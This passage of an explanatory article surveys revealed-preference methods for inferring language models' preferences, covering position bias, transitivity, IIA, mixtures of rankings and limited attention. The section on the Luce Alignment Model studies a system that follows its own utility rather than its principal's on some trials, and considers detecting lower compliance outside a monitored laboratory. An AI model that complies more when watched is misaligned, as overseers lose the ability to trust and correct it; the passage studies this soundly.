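| Reflexivity | The same portfolio under both letters gets equal probability | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is favoured | 1.00 |
| Continuity | Preference passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 |
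| Transitivity | If a beats b and b beats c, a beats c | 0.86–1.00 |
| IIA | Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12–0.92 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.95 on transitivity, where random picks would score 0.5, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86. Some of Haiku's failures may be sampling error, since Buchanan and Foster had to estimate its shares from 25 answers per question. For every model, they averaged the results from the two orders before looking for cycles, so the scores describe preferences with most of the position effect removed.

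A model's choices can be transitive and still violate IIA, because transitivity depends only on which option leads, while IIA depends on the size of the lead. On a single menu, an IIA score of 0.5 means that the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. If those odds started at 100 to 1, the model would still almost always make the same choice, but if they started at 2 to 1, the favourite could change.

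The IIA scores are hard to compare between models because they also depend on $\kappa$. A model that converts value into larger logits will show a larger change in odds for the same change in value. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same preferences but with $\kappa$ set to 1, 2 and 4, the IIA scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50. Among the twelve models, Gemma 4 31B has the lowest IIA score and the largest $\kappa$, and Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score and the smallest $\kappa$.

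Buchanan and Foster's results give only weak support to their suggestion that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to added options are closely related. They point to some models that do badly on both reflexivity and IIA, but the correlation between the two scores across all twelve models is about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores zero on reflexivity and 0.80 on IIA, while Gemma 2 9B scores 0.80 on reflexivity and 0.33 on IIA.

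#### When position decides

Position matters most when options are close in value. Suppose the logit for A is 2 higher than the logit for B, and still 0.5 higher after the two portfolios swap letters. Half the difference between these margins, 0.75, is the gap in value between the portfolios, and half their sum, 1.25, is the bias towards the letter A. The model picks A both times because the bias is larger than the gap in value.

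Buchanan and Foster counted how often this happened in the seven open-weight models, using 1,260 pairs of mirrored questions for each kind of menu:

- When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, position never decided the choice.
- When a higher return came with higher risk, it decided 14% of choices.
- When they chose portfolios of about equal value to the model, it decided 42%, ranging from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

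The push from an option's position varies with the menu, which makes it harder to subtract than a constant push. For Qwen3 8B, the average push was towards the first portfolio in one sample of menus and towards the second in another. The observer can still confidently rank options that are far apart in preference, but the order of options that are close together depends on how well the correction for position works.

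### Do the scores measure value?

To go from logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster also need a formula for value. They use

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\beta$ measures aversion to risk. They found a positive $\beta$ in all twelve models, from 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

The sample question offers two portfolios, one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, the other with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The second is worth more if $\beta$ is below 7/419, about 0.017, so the estimates imply that every model should favour it. But without any position effect, Ministral 3 8B would pick it in about 55% of trials and Gemma 4 31B in more than 99.9%. Most of that difference comes from $\kappa$, so a choice share near one half can mean either that a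 model values two options about equally or that it converts differences in value into small logits.

After a correction for position, the formula accounted for 89 to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps. Buchanan and Foster had selected those menus to estimate $\beta$ precisely, which favours large differences between portfolios. On random menus from the same grid, the formula accounted for 48 to 71%. Some drop is expected when the differences are smaller, but as with the held-out pairs, testing on widely spaced options makes a model of preferences look better than it is. The estimates of $\beta$ changed by at most 12%.

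Changing the prompt's wording moved some estimates much further. When the prompt presented the same portfolios in a compact format, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to ignoring risk. The estimate for Gemma 4 31B barely changed. The assumption that logits measure a stable value is therefore a good approximation for some models on these portfolios and a poor one for others.

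Buchanan and Foster also checked the method on a model whose preferences they knew. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a $\beta$ of 0.0001, and separately towards 0.0045, then estimated $\beta$ from the model's choices on menus it had not seen in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456, so the method can recover a preference that has the assumed form. The test cannot show that an ordinary model's preferences have that form, because this model was trained to have it.

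### When the model reasons first

The exact result covers a single token. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the share of A is an average over all the texts it might write:

$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

Here $r$ is one possible piece of reasoning. The model still samples the final letter from a softmax, but by then the reasoning has often settled the choice, so choices vary between trials mainly because the model writes different reasoning. An observer can still fit Bradley–Terry scores to the resulting shares, but must then assume that the noise is Gumbel, as with people.

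Buchanan and Foster tested four small open-weight models with and without reasoning. The estimated push from position was larger with reasoning in all four, although they had expected that reasoning might reduce it, and it changed direction in Qwen3 8B. Part of the increase reflects scale, because $\kappa$ rose too. Dividing the push by $\kappa$ converts it to percentage points of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 points without reasoning and 14 with it. The value rose from 3.9 to 6.4 points for Ministral 3 8B and from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma 2 9B. Estimated risk aversion, $\beta$, fell in two models and rose in the other two.

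This is compatible with Tak and colleagues' finding that consistency improved after reasoning, since a model can form fewer cycles and still favour one position more strongly. Neither study provides much evidence about how leading models behave when they reason at length, and an observer has to measure the shares for those models from complete answers.

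## What if the system has more than one ranking?

The single-score models treat every contradiction as an error in following one ranking. A system may instead have several rankings, each consistent, and follow different ones on different trials. Language models learn from text by millions of people who disagree with each other, so their answers may reflect more than one set of values. An observer who fits one ranking to all the answers may then report an order that the system never follows.

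### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that voters with consistent rankings can produce a cycle when the majority decides between each pair of candidates. The same arithmetic applies to one model that answers many times. Suppose that on each trial it draws one of these rankings, with equal probability, and picks accordingly:

- metaphors > clues > sorting
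- clues > sorting > metaphors
- sorting > metaphors > clues

Two of the three rankings put metaphors above clues, two put clues above sorting, and two put sorting above metaphors. The option favored in each pair therefore wins two thirds of the trials, and the majority choices form a cycle. Repeating the questions makes the observer more certain of this cycle, whereas it would eliminate a cycle caused by noise around a Bradley–Terry ranking.

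If the model follows its rankings without error, it needs at least three of them to produce a cycle. With two, the majority choice on every pair matches whichever ranking the model uses more often. Two can be enough if the model follows one of them loosely. Suppose it always obeys A > B > C in 40% of trials, and in the other 60% it follows Bradley–Terry scores that put C above B and B above A, each by 1.2. Overall, A beats B in 54% of trials, B beats C in 54%, and C beats A in 55%. The cycle appears because the model, when following the loose ranking, picks C over A about 92% of the time but picks C over B and B over A only about 77% of the time, whereas it follows the strict ranking every time on all three pairs.

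### Which choice shares fit a mixture

Statisticians call this kind of random draw a mixture of rankings. It can explain many contradictions, but not all of them. Suppose A beats B in 90% of trials and B beats C in 90%. In at least 80% of trials, the model must then have drawn a ranking with A above B and B above C, and every such ranking puts A above C. In general,

$$P(A \succ C) \;\ge\; P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - 1$$

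Condorcet's shares just meet this limit, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. No mixture can produce a three-option cycle in which every winner takes more than two thirds of the trials. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) notes that with up to five options, checking this inequality on every triple is enough to show that some mixture fits. Longer lists need further conditions.

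Under a mixture of rankings, adding an option to the menu also cannot raise another option's share, because any ranking that puts an option first on the longer menu also puts it first on the shorter one. In PrefGraph's hiring example, GPT-4o-mini picked "hold" only when "reject" was also on the menu. If the model gives the same answer to each menu every time, no mixture can explain its choices.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) compares mixtures with the idea that some pairs are hard to compare. An agent who ranks A > B > C but struggles to compare A with C could choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. No mixture can produce these shares. Condorcet's cycle, however, can come from a mixture but not from a single ranking with hard comparisons.

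Some data fit both explanations. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61%. Under Bradley–Terry, that last share should be at least 84%. Si shows that the shares could come from four groups of people who never make a mistake:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat > M&M's > fruit snacks | 58% |
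| Fruit snacks > KitKat > M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks > M&M's > KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat > fruit snacks > M&M's | 3% |

Si examined two datasets, this one and one of image similarity judgements. In both, differences between people explained the pooled choices better than hard comparisons did.

A mixture of rankings fits less well within a single language model. Wasson and colleagues collected 60 sets of moral choices, and only 13 fitted a mixture. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each passed the test on five of their 12 sets, Grok 4.1 Fast on three, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on none. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so sampling error can explain at most a few of the failures.

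Averaging each model's 12 sets reversed the result. Four of the five models then fitted a mixture, including Gemini, even though none of its individual sets had passed. Averaging pulls choice shares towards one half, and any three shares between one third and two thirds satisfy the inequality. Averaging sets with different orders also makes them look like draws from several rankings. If a mixture appears only in the averaged data, the model's ranking may therefore depend on the question rather than vary between trials of the same question.

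### Testing for a single score

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young, is the most direct study of mixtures in language models. They tested seven open-weight models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, on four tasks:

- choosing the funnier of two jokes
- choosing which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
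- choosing the US city with the larger population
- choosing the isotope with the longer half-life

The tasks about cities and isotopes have right answers, so they concern preferences only by analogy. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The models compared every pair in both orders and under four versions of the instructions, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

Chawla and colleagues first tested strong stochastic transitivity. For each triple A, B, C in descending order of Borda score, they measured how far A's share against C fell below the larger of A's share against B and B's share against C, and averaged the shortfalls. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they simulated 1,000 datasets from a fitted curve that predicts each pair's share from the gap between the two options' Borda scores. They required only that a wider gap never lower the predicted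 share.

The observed shortfall was larger than sampling error would produce in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained significant at the 5% level when the researchers analysed each version of the instructions and each order separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Analysing each order separately does not remove the effect of position. An item's place in the researchers' numbered list still determines whether it comes first in the prompt, so a constant bias towards the first option can produce a cycle by itself. Suppose a model ranks C above B and B above A, with Bradley–Terry gaps of 0.7, and being listed first adds 1 to an item's score. If A always appears before B and C, and B before C, then A beats B in 57% of trials, B beats C in 57%, and C beats A in 60%.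 Pooling the two orders cancels a constant bias, but the pooled data also mix the different wordings. Averaging the two orders within each wording would solve both problems if the bias were the same for every pair, but Buchanan and Foster found that it varies.

#### What the test can reject

Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise on every option is independent and has the same distribution, although Chawla and colleagues write that all such models satisfy it. Under that condition, a larger gap in scores always means a larger share of choices for the higher-scoring option, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

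Without identical distributions, even cycles are possible. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of four unusual dice:

| Die | Faces | Average roll |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each in two thirds of rolls. If each roll is an option's value on one trial, this is a random utility model with independent noise.

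A mixture of rankings is also a random utility model, because drawing a ranking amounts to drawing a value for every option at once, with the noise on one option related to the noise on the others. The test can therefore reject Bradley–Terry and the equal-variance version of Thurstone's model, but not random utility as a whole. It also cannot reject the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model's unequal variances allow violations of strong stochastic transitivity, though not majority cycles.

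Some of the choices form cycles. In the moral dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

### How many rankings?

To look for separate rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k w_k\left[\frac{q_k}{2} + \frac{1-q_k}{1+e^{-(\lambda_{ik}-\lambda_{jk})}}\right]$$

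Each component $k$ has its own score $\lambda_{ik}$ for every item $i$, and the model follows that component with probability $w_k$. In a fraction $q_k$ of those trials, it tosses a fair coin instead. The analysis allowed up to five components and started from assumptions that favour a small number.

The table shows the effective number of components, which is 1 when one component has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

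| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Nine of the 28 fits found essentially one ranking, but the test of strong stochastic transitivity rejected a single score in those cases too. One of them, OLMo on half-lives, had an excess shortfall of nearly 8 percentage points, among the largest in the study. Something other than multiple rankings must be producing the contradictions in these nine cases.

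The highest counts are also doubtful. An effective number of 4.9 is almost the maximum the fit allowed, so the true number could be higher, or the fit could be using extra components to approximate something that isn't a mixture. Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known components. The recovered scores matched the true ones almost perfectly with one component, but the correlation fell to 0.95 with five, and most of the error was in the components with little weight. Recovery also failed when many components were similar or when coin-tossing dominated. Because the artificial data came from the same mixture model, these tests show only that the method can find components that exist.

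Pairs left out of the fitting provide an independent test of the mixture, which usually predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. So OLMo's 4.9 components for city populations do not necessarily mean that it has nearly five useful rankings of cities.

#### What the components contain

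On the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues also fitted human answers from an earlier survey. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors saving children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favors saving doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. In this task, it seems reasonable to describe the components as different values.

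That description makes no sense for city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B has two components that rank Denver third of the 50 cities and a dominant component that ranks it 41st. The model seems to make a consistent error about Denver. The same statistical pattern can therefore come from conflicting values or from errors about a few facts, and an observer has to examine the components' contents to tell which. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that related noise across comparisons could also look like several components.

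#### Can pairs identify the components?

Very different mixtures can produce the same choice shares. Consider two models that each draw between two rankings with equal probability:

- One draws metaphors > clues > sorting or its exact reverse.
- The other draws clues > metaphors > sorting or its exact reverse.

Given any two of the tasks, both models pick each one half the time. A menu of all three would distinguish the models, because the first would never pick clues and the second would never pick metaphors.

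Assuming that each component has the Bradley–Terry form narrows the possibilities. With four options, two components have seven unknowns (three score differences each, plus the weight) but only six pairs to determine them. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with five or more options, exact shares on all pairs identify both components except in rare special cases. If the choices are made from menus of three, four options are enough. Neither result covers the four or five components in some of the fits above, or the added coin-tossing.

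This is difficult partly because an observer does not know which answers came from the same component. The observer can ask one person many questions and assume that the same ranking produced all the answers. When a language model is asked each question in a fresh context, the observer can no longer assume this.

It is also unclear when a language model would draw a ranking. A model that reasons before answering can settle on different values in different samples of reasoning. But when a model answers the same prompt immediately, only the sampling of the token varies between trials. Its choices might still occur in the proportions that a mixture of rankings would produce. For example, if 60% of the writers in its training data would choose A, a model that predicts their text well gives A a probability of 60%. The mixture then describes the people the model learned from, and the model never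 adopts one of their rankings for a whole trial.

### When one of the rankings belongs to the user

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, studies a more specific mixture, in which an AI system chooses on behalf of a person, the principal. On some trials it follows the principal's preferences, and on others it follows its own. In this Luce Alignment Model, the probability of picking option $x$ from menu $S$ is

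$$P(x,S) = \alpha\,L_u(x,S) + (1-\alpha)\,L_v(x,S)$$

Here $u$ is the principal's utility and $v$ is the system's own. $L_u(x,S)$ is the share that Luce's rule gives option $x$ in set $S$ when the utilities $u$ are the weights, and $L_v(x,S)$ is the same for $v$. The compliance weight $\alpha$ is the probability that the system follows the principal. It is unrelated to Sen's contraction condition, which is also called $\alpha$. $L_u$ and $L_v$ each follow Luce's rule, so each satisfies IIA.

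The model separates alignment, which is how similar $u$ and $v$ are, from compliance. A system with the same utility as its principal chooses as the principal would, however compliant it is. A fully compliant system also chooses this way, whatever its own utility. The two systems therefore make the same choices, but a small fall in compliance could do harm only in the second.

Suppose three options have utilities $u = (6, 3, 1)$ for the principal and $v = (1, 3, 6)$ for the system, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The shares, in percent and in the order of the options, are as follows:

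| Menu | Following the principal | Following its own utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 67, 33 | 25, 75 | 46, 54 |
| {1, 3} | 86, 14 | 14, 86 | 50, 50 |
| {2, 3} | 75, 25 | 33, 67 | 54, 46 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 60, 30, 10 | 10, 30, 60 | 35, 30, 35 |

Two rules that each satisfy IIA can produce a menu reversal when a system mixes them. Here, the system picks option 1 46% of the time and option 2 54% of the time when they are the only choices. When option 3 is added, it picks option 1 35% of the time and option 2 30%. The system picks option 3 in 60% of the choices that follow its own utility, but in only 10% of those that follow the principal. Among the remaining choices, the share that follows the principal, who prefers option 1, therefore rises from 50% to 69%.

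An observer who used only choices between pairs of options would rank option 2 first and the other two as tied. Neither the principal nor the system ranks option 2 first, and the system picks it least often from the full menu.

#### Recovering the system's own utility

If the observer can also see the principal's choices, the violations of IIA reveal $\alpha$. Write $a_S(x)$ for the system's share of option $x$ on menu $S$ and $h_S(x)$ for the principal's. For two menus $S$ and $T$ that both contain options 1 and 2, Suleymanov defines

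$$\Delta = a_S(1)\,a_T(2) - a_S(2)\,a_T(1)$$

$$\Phi = a_S(1)\,h_T(2) - a_S(2)\,h_T(1) + h_S(1)\,a_T(2) - h_S(2)\,a_T(1)$$

$\Delta$ is zero when the system's odds between the two options are the same on both menus, so it measures how much the system violates IIA. $\Phi$ similarly compares the system's choices with the principal's. Substituting the model into these formulas gives $\Delta = \alpha(1-\alpha)X$ and $\Phi = (1-\alpha)X$, where $X$ depends only on the two utilities and the menus. Dividing $\Delta$ by $\Phi$ therefore gives $\alpha$.

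In the example, let $S$ be the full menu and $T$ the pair {1, 2}. Then $\Delta$ is 0.052 and $\Phi$ is 0.104, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. The observer can now subtract the principal's part. For option 1 on the full menu, this gives (0.35 − 0.5 × 0.60)/0.5 = 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.30 for option 2 and 0.60 for option 3, so the observer recovers $v$ in the ratio 1:3:6.

The estimate needs a lot of data because it divides one small difference by another. If the principal's shares are known exactly, the standard error of $\alpha$ would be about 0.23 with 100 trials of each of these two menus, and about 0.07 with 1,000 trials of each. If the system's choices match the principal's exactly, collecting more data cannot distinguish compliance from alignment.

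#### Two utilities without names

The observer can still recover the two utilities from the system's choices alone in most cases, provided there are at least four options. Suleymanov gives an example with $u = (1, 2, 4, 5)$, $v = (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2)$ and $\alpha = 0.75$. The observer fixes the first option's utility at 1 and solves a cubic equation for each of the others. The solutions for the second option are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. One of the three is spurious, and each possible pair implies a value of $\alpha$. Only the pair 2 and 0.8 implies a value that also works for the third and fourth options.

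The observer learns how much the two utilities disagree but cannot tell which one belongs to the principal. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ and replacing $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$ leaves every choice share unchanged, so the same data could come from a system that follows its principal 75% of the time or 25% of the time.

This matters for one of Suleymanov's proposed uses, comparing compliance in a monitored laboratory with compliance in ordinary use. If a system followed its principal 80% of the time in the laboratory and 20% of the time outside it, an observer who had only its choices would get the same two possible values, 0.8 and 0.2, in both settings. To tell which value is correct in each setting, the observer would need to know the principal's utility from another source, such as laboratory choices by the same person among the same options.

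#### Checking the assumptions

The Luce Alignment Model assumes exactly two Luce rules and a compliance weight that is the same for every menu. When the principal's choices are available, an observer can test these assumptions by calculating $\alpha$ from many pairs of menus, since under the model every pair should give the same value.

Suppose the system in the example follows its principal in 50% of trials on pairs but in 70% on the full menu. Comparing the full menu with {1, 2} gives an estimate of 0.77, comparing it with {1, 3} gives 1.00, and comparing it with {2, 3} gives −0.07, which cannot be a probability. An observer who made only the first comparison would get a plausible estimate, but it would be higher than the system's compliance on any menu. Suleymanov points to an earlier model of influence between people, by Chambers, Cuhadaroglu and Masatlioglu, in which the weights vary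 with the menu.

The assumption that the system's own choices follow one Luce rule is questionable for language models. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, all twelve models violated IIA to some degree when the researchers measured the models' own preferences. An IIA violation therefore doesn't prove that a system is dividing its choices between its principal's utility and another one. The violation could also come from the positions of the options, a response to the added option, or several rankings within the system's own part of the mixture.

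Another check is to change the principal. Suleymanov notes that an experimenter can generate the principal's choices artificially, so the observer can run the same menus with several invented principals. If the system has a utility of its own, the recovered $v$ should stay the same each time. If $v$ changes with the principal, it partly reflects how the system interprets the instructions.

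## What if the system misreads the menu or learns from it?

Every account so far is based on the assumption that the system chooses from the menu the observer wrote. But a system that has one fixed ranking and applies it without mistakes can still violate WARP if it overlooks some of the options, misunderstands what they are, or treats the list itself as a clue about the situation.

If a system picks A from a menu containing B, this shows that it ranks A above B only if it considered B. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and takes the best item there. The choice shows nothing about how items on later pages rank, and one of them may be the person's favourite. An AI agent that shops through a search tool can miss options in the same way. If the observer assumes nothing about which options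 the system overlooks, the picks reveal nothing about its ranking, because the system may have considered only the option it picked.

### Limited attention

Masatlioglu and colleagues restore some of the inference with a single condition. Let $\Gamma(S)$ be the options that the chooser considers on menu $S$. Then

$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus \{x\}) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S)$$

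A rule for which options a chooser considers is called an attention filter if removing an ignored option does not change which options are considered. The term is unrelated to the "attention" layers inside language models. A buyer who compares only the three cheapest suppliers has an attention filter, because the same three remain when a more expensive supplier leaves the market. The chooser takes the highest-ranked option among those considered.

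Suppose the chooser picks x from a menu, but picks something else after the observer removes another option, y. If the chooser had ignored y, removing it would not have changed the considered options, and the chooser would have picked x again. The chooser must have considered y and taken x instead, so x ranks above y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the picks reveal only these comparisons and those that follow by transitivity.

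Here, unlike in the usual case, the observer can learn about the ranking only from picks that violate WARP. If the picks obey WARP, removing an unchosen option never changes the pick, so the observer learns nothing about the ranking.

Assuming limited attention moves c from last place under the Houtman–Maks method to first in the example of four contradictory picks from the discussion of nearest rankings. The model picked a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, a from {a, c}, and c from all three. Removing a from the full menu changes the pick from c to b, so under limited attention c ranks above a. Removing b changes the pick from c to a, so c also ranks above b. Under this assumption, c is the model's favourite, and the model overlooked it in both pairs that included it.

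The order of a and b is still undetermined. Masatlioglu and Nakajima's *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention* proposes several ways to fill such gaps. One is to treat each pick as a preference unless that conflicts with the revealed comparisons. The model picked a from {a, b}, so this method gives c > a > b.

#### A case where unanimous choices mislead

Limited attention can also make a comparison wrong even when no pick ever contradicts it, and Bernheim and Rangel keep such comparisons. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who ranks four products t > x > z > y but visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. The supermarket always puts y and z there when it has them, x and y are too bulky to share an aisle, and t goes there only if the other products leave space.

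| Products in stock | First aisle | Shopper takes |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |
| x, y | y | y |

The shopper never takes x when y is in stock, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts y above x. But the shopper switches from z to x when y sells out, which puts z above y, and from x to t when z sells out, which puts x above z. By transitivity, x ranks above y, as it does in the shopper's true ranking.

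#### Does it describe language models?

In PrefGraph's hiring example, GPT-4o-mini picked "hold" when the menu included "reject" but picked "phone screen" when it didn't. Limited attention could explain this switch, as could the compromise effect. Under limited attention, the switch implies that the model ranks "hold" above "reject". It doesn't show how the model ranks "hold" against "phone screen", because the model could have overlooked "hold" on the shorter menu or "phone screen" on the longer one.

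A model probably would not overlook one of three short options in its prompt. An option that is almost never chosen can still have an influence, as Rajput and colleagues' unrelated labels showed. Overlooking is more likely when a system has to search for its options or work through a very long list.

Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) point out that limited attention is hardly testable with few options. With three options, all 24 possible choice functions are consistent with it. Removing an option is informative only when the menu contains all three, so every revealed comparison ranks the option chosen from that menu above another, and such comparisons cannot form a cycle.

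With four tasks, some picks do refute it:

- From metaphors, clues and sorting, the model picks metaphors, but without clues it picks sorting.
- From metaphors, clues and conversion, the model picks clues, but without metaphors it picks conversion.

The first change implies that the system ranks metaphors above clues, and the second implies the reverse, so no attention filter fits both. Even when a filter does fit, the system may not be choosing as it does because it overlooks options. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show in *Limited attention and models of choice* that many other models of choice are mathematically special cases of limited attention.

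### When the system reads a different menu

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) consider systems that can add options to a menu as well as miss them. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization from the economics literature. The system defines economics more broadly than the user does and recommends an article from the *Annual Review of Political Science*.

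Their model has two parts, a strict ranking and an interpretation operator $I$. The operator maps each menu $S$ to the set $I(S)$ of options the system actually considers, and the system picks the highest-ranked of these. The observer sees the menu and the pick but not $I(S)$. They suggest that one way to think of $I(S)$ is as the material a system retrieves before it answers.

The operator must be monotonic:

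$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; I(S) \subseteq I(T)$$

A system may misunderstand both "economics" and "social science", but if it knows that the first is part of the second, it considers everything for a social science request that it considers for an economics request. This property is called monotonicity. Attention filters need not have it, because a chooser may overlook an option on a long list that it would notice on a short one.

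Under monotonicity, if the system picks x from a menu and y from a smaller menu inside it, x ranks above y. The system considered y on the smaller menu, so it also considered y on the larger one, where it picked x instead.

Kops and Tsakas's test, No Shifted Cycles, requires that the comparisons from this rule never form a cycle. In the shortest case, if the system picks y from one menu and x from a larger menu containing the first, it must never pick x from some menu and y from a larger menu containing that one. Longer chains of comparisons must not lead back to their starting point either. Kops and Tsakas prove that a ranking and a monotonic operator can explain the picks exactly when the picks pass this test.

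#### Three rankings, one set of picks

Suppose a system misunderstands "sorting words" as another name for writing crossword clues. Its picks from all seven menus of three tasks, including the menus with only one task, are as follows:

| Menu | What the system considers | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors | Metaphors | Metaphors |
| Clues | Clues | Clues |
| Sorting | Clues | Clues |
| Metaphors, clues | Metaphors, clues | Metaphors |
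| Metaphors, sorting | Metaphors, clues | Metaphors |
| Clues, sorting | Clues | Clues |
| All three | Metaphors, clues | Metaphors |

The rule lets us infer only that the system ranks metaphors above clues. The system never considers sorting, so sorting could rank first, second or last, and all three rankings fit the data equally well.

An observer who offered only menus of two or three tasks would not notice anything wrong, because those four picks fit the ranking metaphors > clues > sorting and obey WARP. Yet the system might like sorting best. A user who ranked the tasks metaphors > clues > sorting would make the same four picks. Kops and Tsakas apply this to alignment, noting that a system's recommendations can all agree with a person's preferences while its own ranking differs. Here, only the menu that lists sorting alone exposes the misreading.

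#### What double monotonicity adds

The system in the example reads two different menus, {clues} and {sorting}, as the same set. Double monotonicity rules this out by making the condition work in both directions:

$$S \subseteq T \;\Leftrightarrow\; I(S) \subseteq I(T)$$

With three tasks, the considered set must now grow each time the menu grows from one task to two and then to all three, so the considered sets must have one, two and three members. The system therefore reads each task as exactly one task and never reads two tasks as the same one, so it can misread the menu only by swapping the tasks' names.

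The menus with one task then reveal the swaps, and the pairs reveal the whole ranking. In an example by Kops and Tsakas, translated here into tasks, the system ranks metaphors > clues > sorting, but it reads "metaphors" as clues, "clues" as sorting, and "sorting" as metaphors.

| Menu | What the system considers | Pick | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors | Clues | Clues | No |
| Clues | Sorting | Sorting | No |
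| Sorting | Metaphors | Metaphors | No |
| Metaphors, clues | Clues, sorting | Clues | Yes |
| Clues, sorting | Sorting, metaphors | Metaphors | No |
| Metaphors, sorting | Clues, metaphors | Metaphors | Yes |
| All three | All three | Metaphors | Yes |

The picks violate WARP because the system picks clues from {metaphors, clues} but metaphors from all three. Once the observer undoes the swaps, every pick follows the ranking. Double monotonicity makes the misreading consistent, but the system still recommends metaphors to someone who asked for clues or sorting.

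Kops and Tsakas remove the error by adding idempotence, which requires that interpreting an already interpreted menu changes nothing, so $I(I(S)) = I(S)$. A system that swaps names fails this condition because a second reading swaps them again. Only a system that reads every menu correctly satisfies both conditions, and its picks obey WARP.

The same is true under ordinary monotonicity if the system always picks an option on the menu. When offered only sorting, it must pick sorting, so it considers sorting there and on every larger menu that lists it. This holds for every other task too, so the system considers everything on the menu and picks the highest-ranked option listed. Monotonic misreading could explain GPT-4o-mini's hiring reversal only if the model would have chosen something else when offered "hold" alone.

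In most experiments on language models, the model answers with a letter, which can hide a misreading because every valid letter stands for a listed option. Wang and colleagues also had the model carry out the task it chose. If a model wrote the letter for sorting and then produced crossword clues, the mismatch would reveal a misreading.

### When the menu carries information

A system can also read every option correctly and still learn about one option from the others on the list. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave an early example in 1957. A diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs. The diner infers from the frog's legs that the kitchen can probably be trusted with a steak.

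Amartya Sen (1993) generalizes from cases like this in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Two statements can contradict each other by themselves, but an observer can't call it contradictory to pick chicken on one occasion and steak on another without specifying what the diner was trying to achieve.

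The argument covers two kinds of menu effect. In the restaurant example, the menu changes what the chooser believes about an option. In the example of the dinner guest who leaves the last apple, the menu changes what taking the apple means.

#### A moderation case

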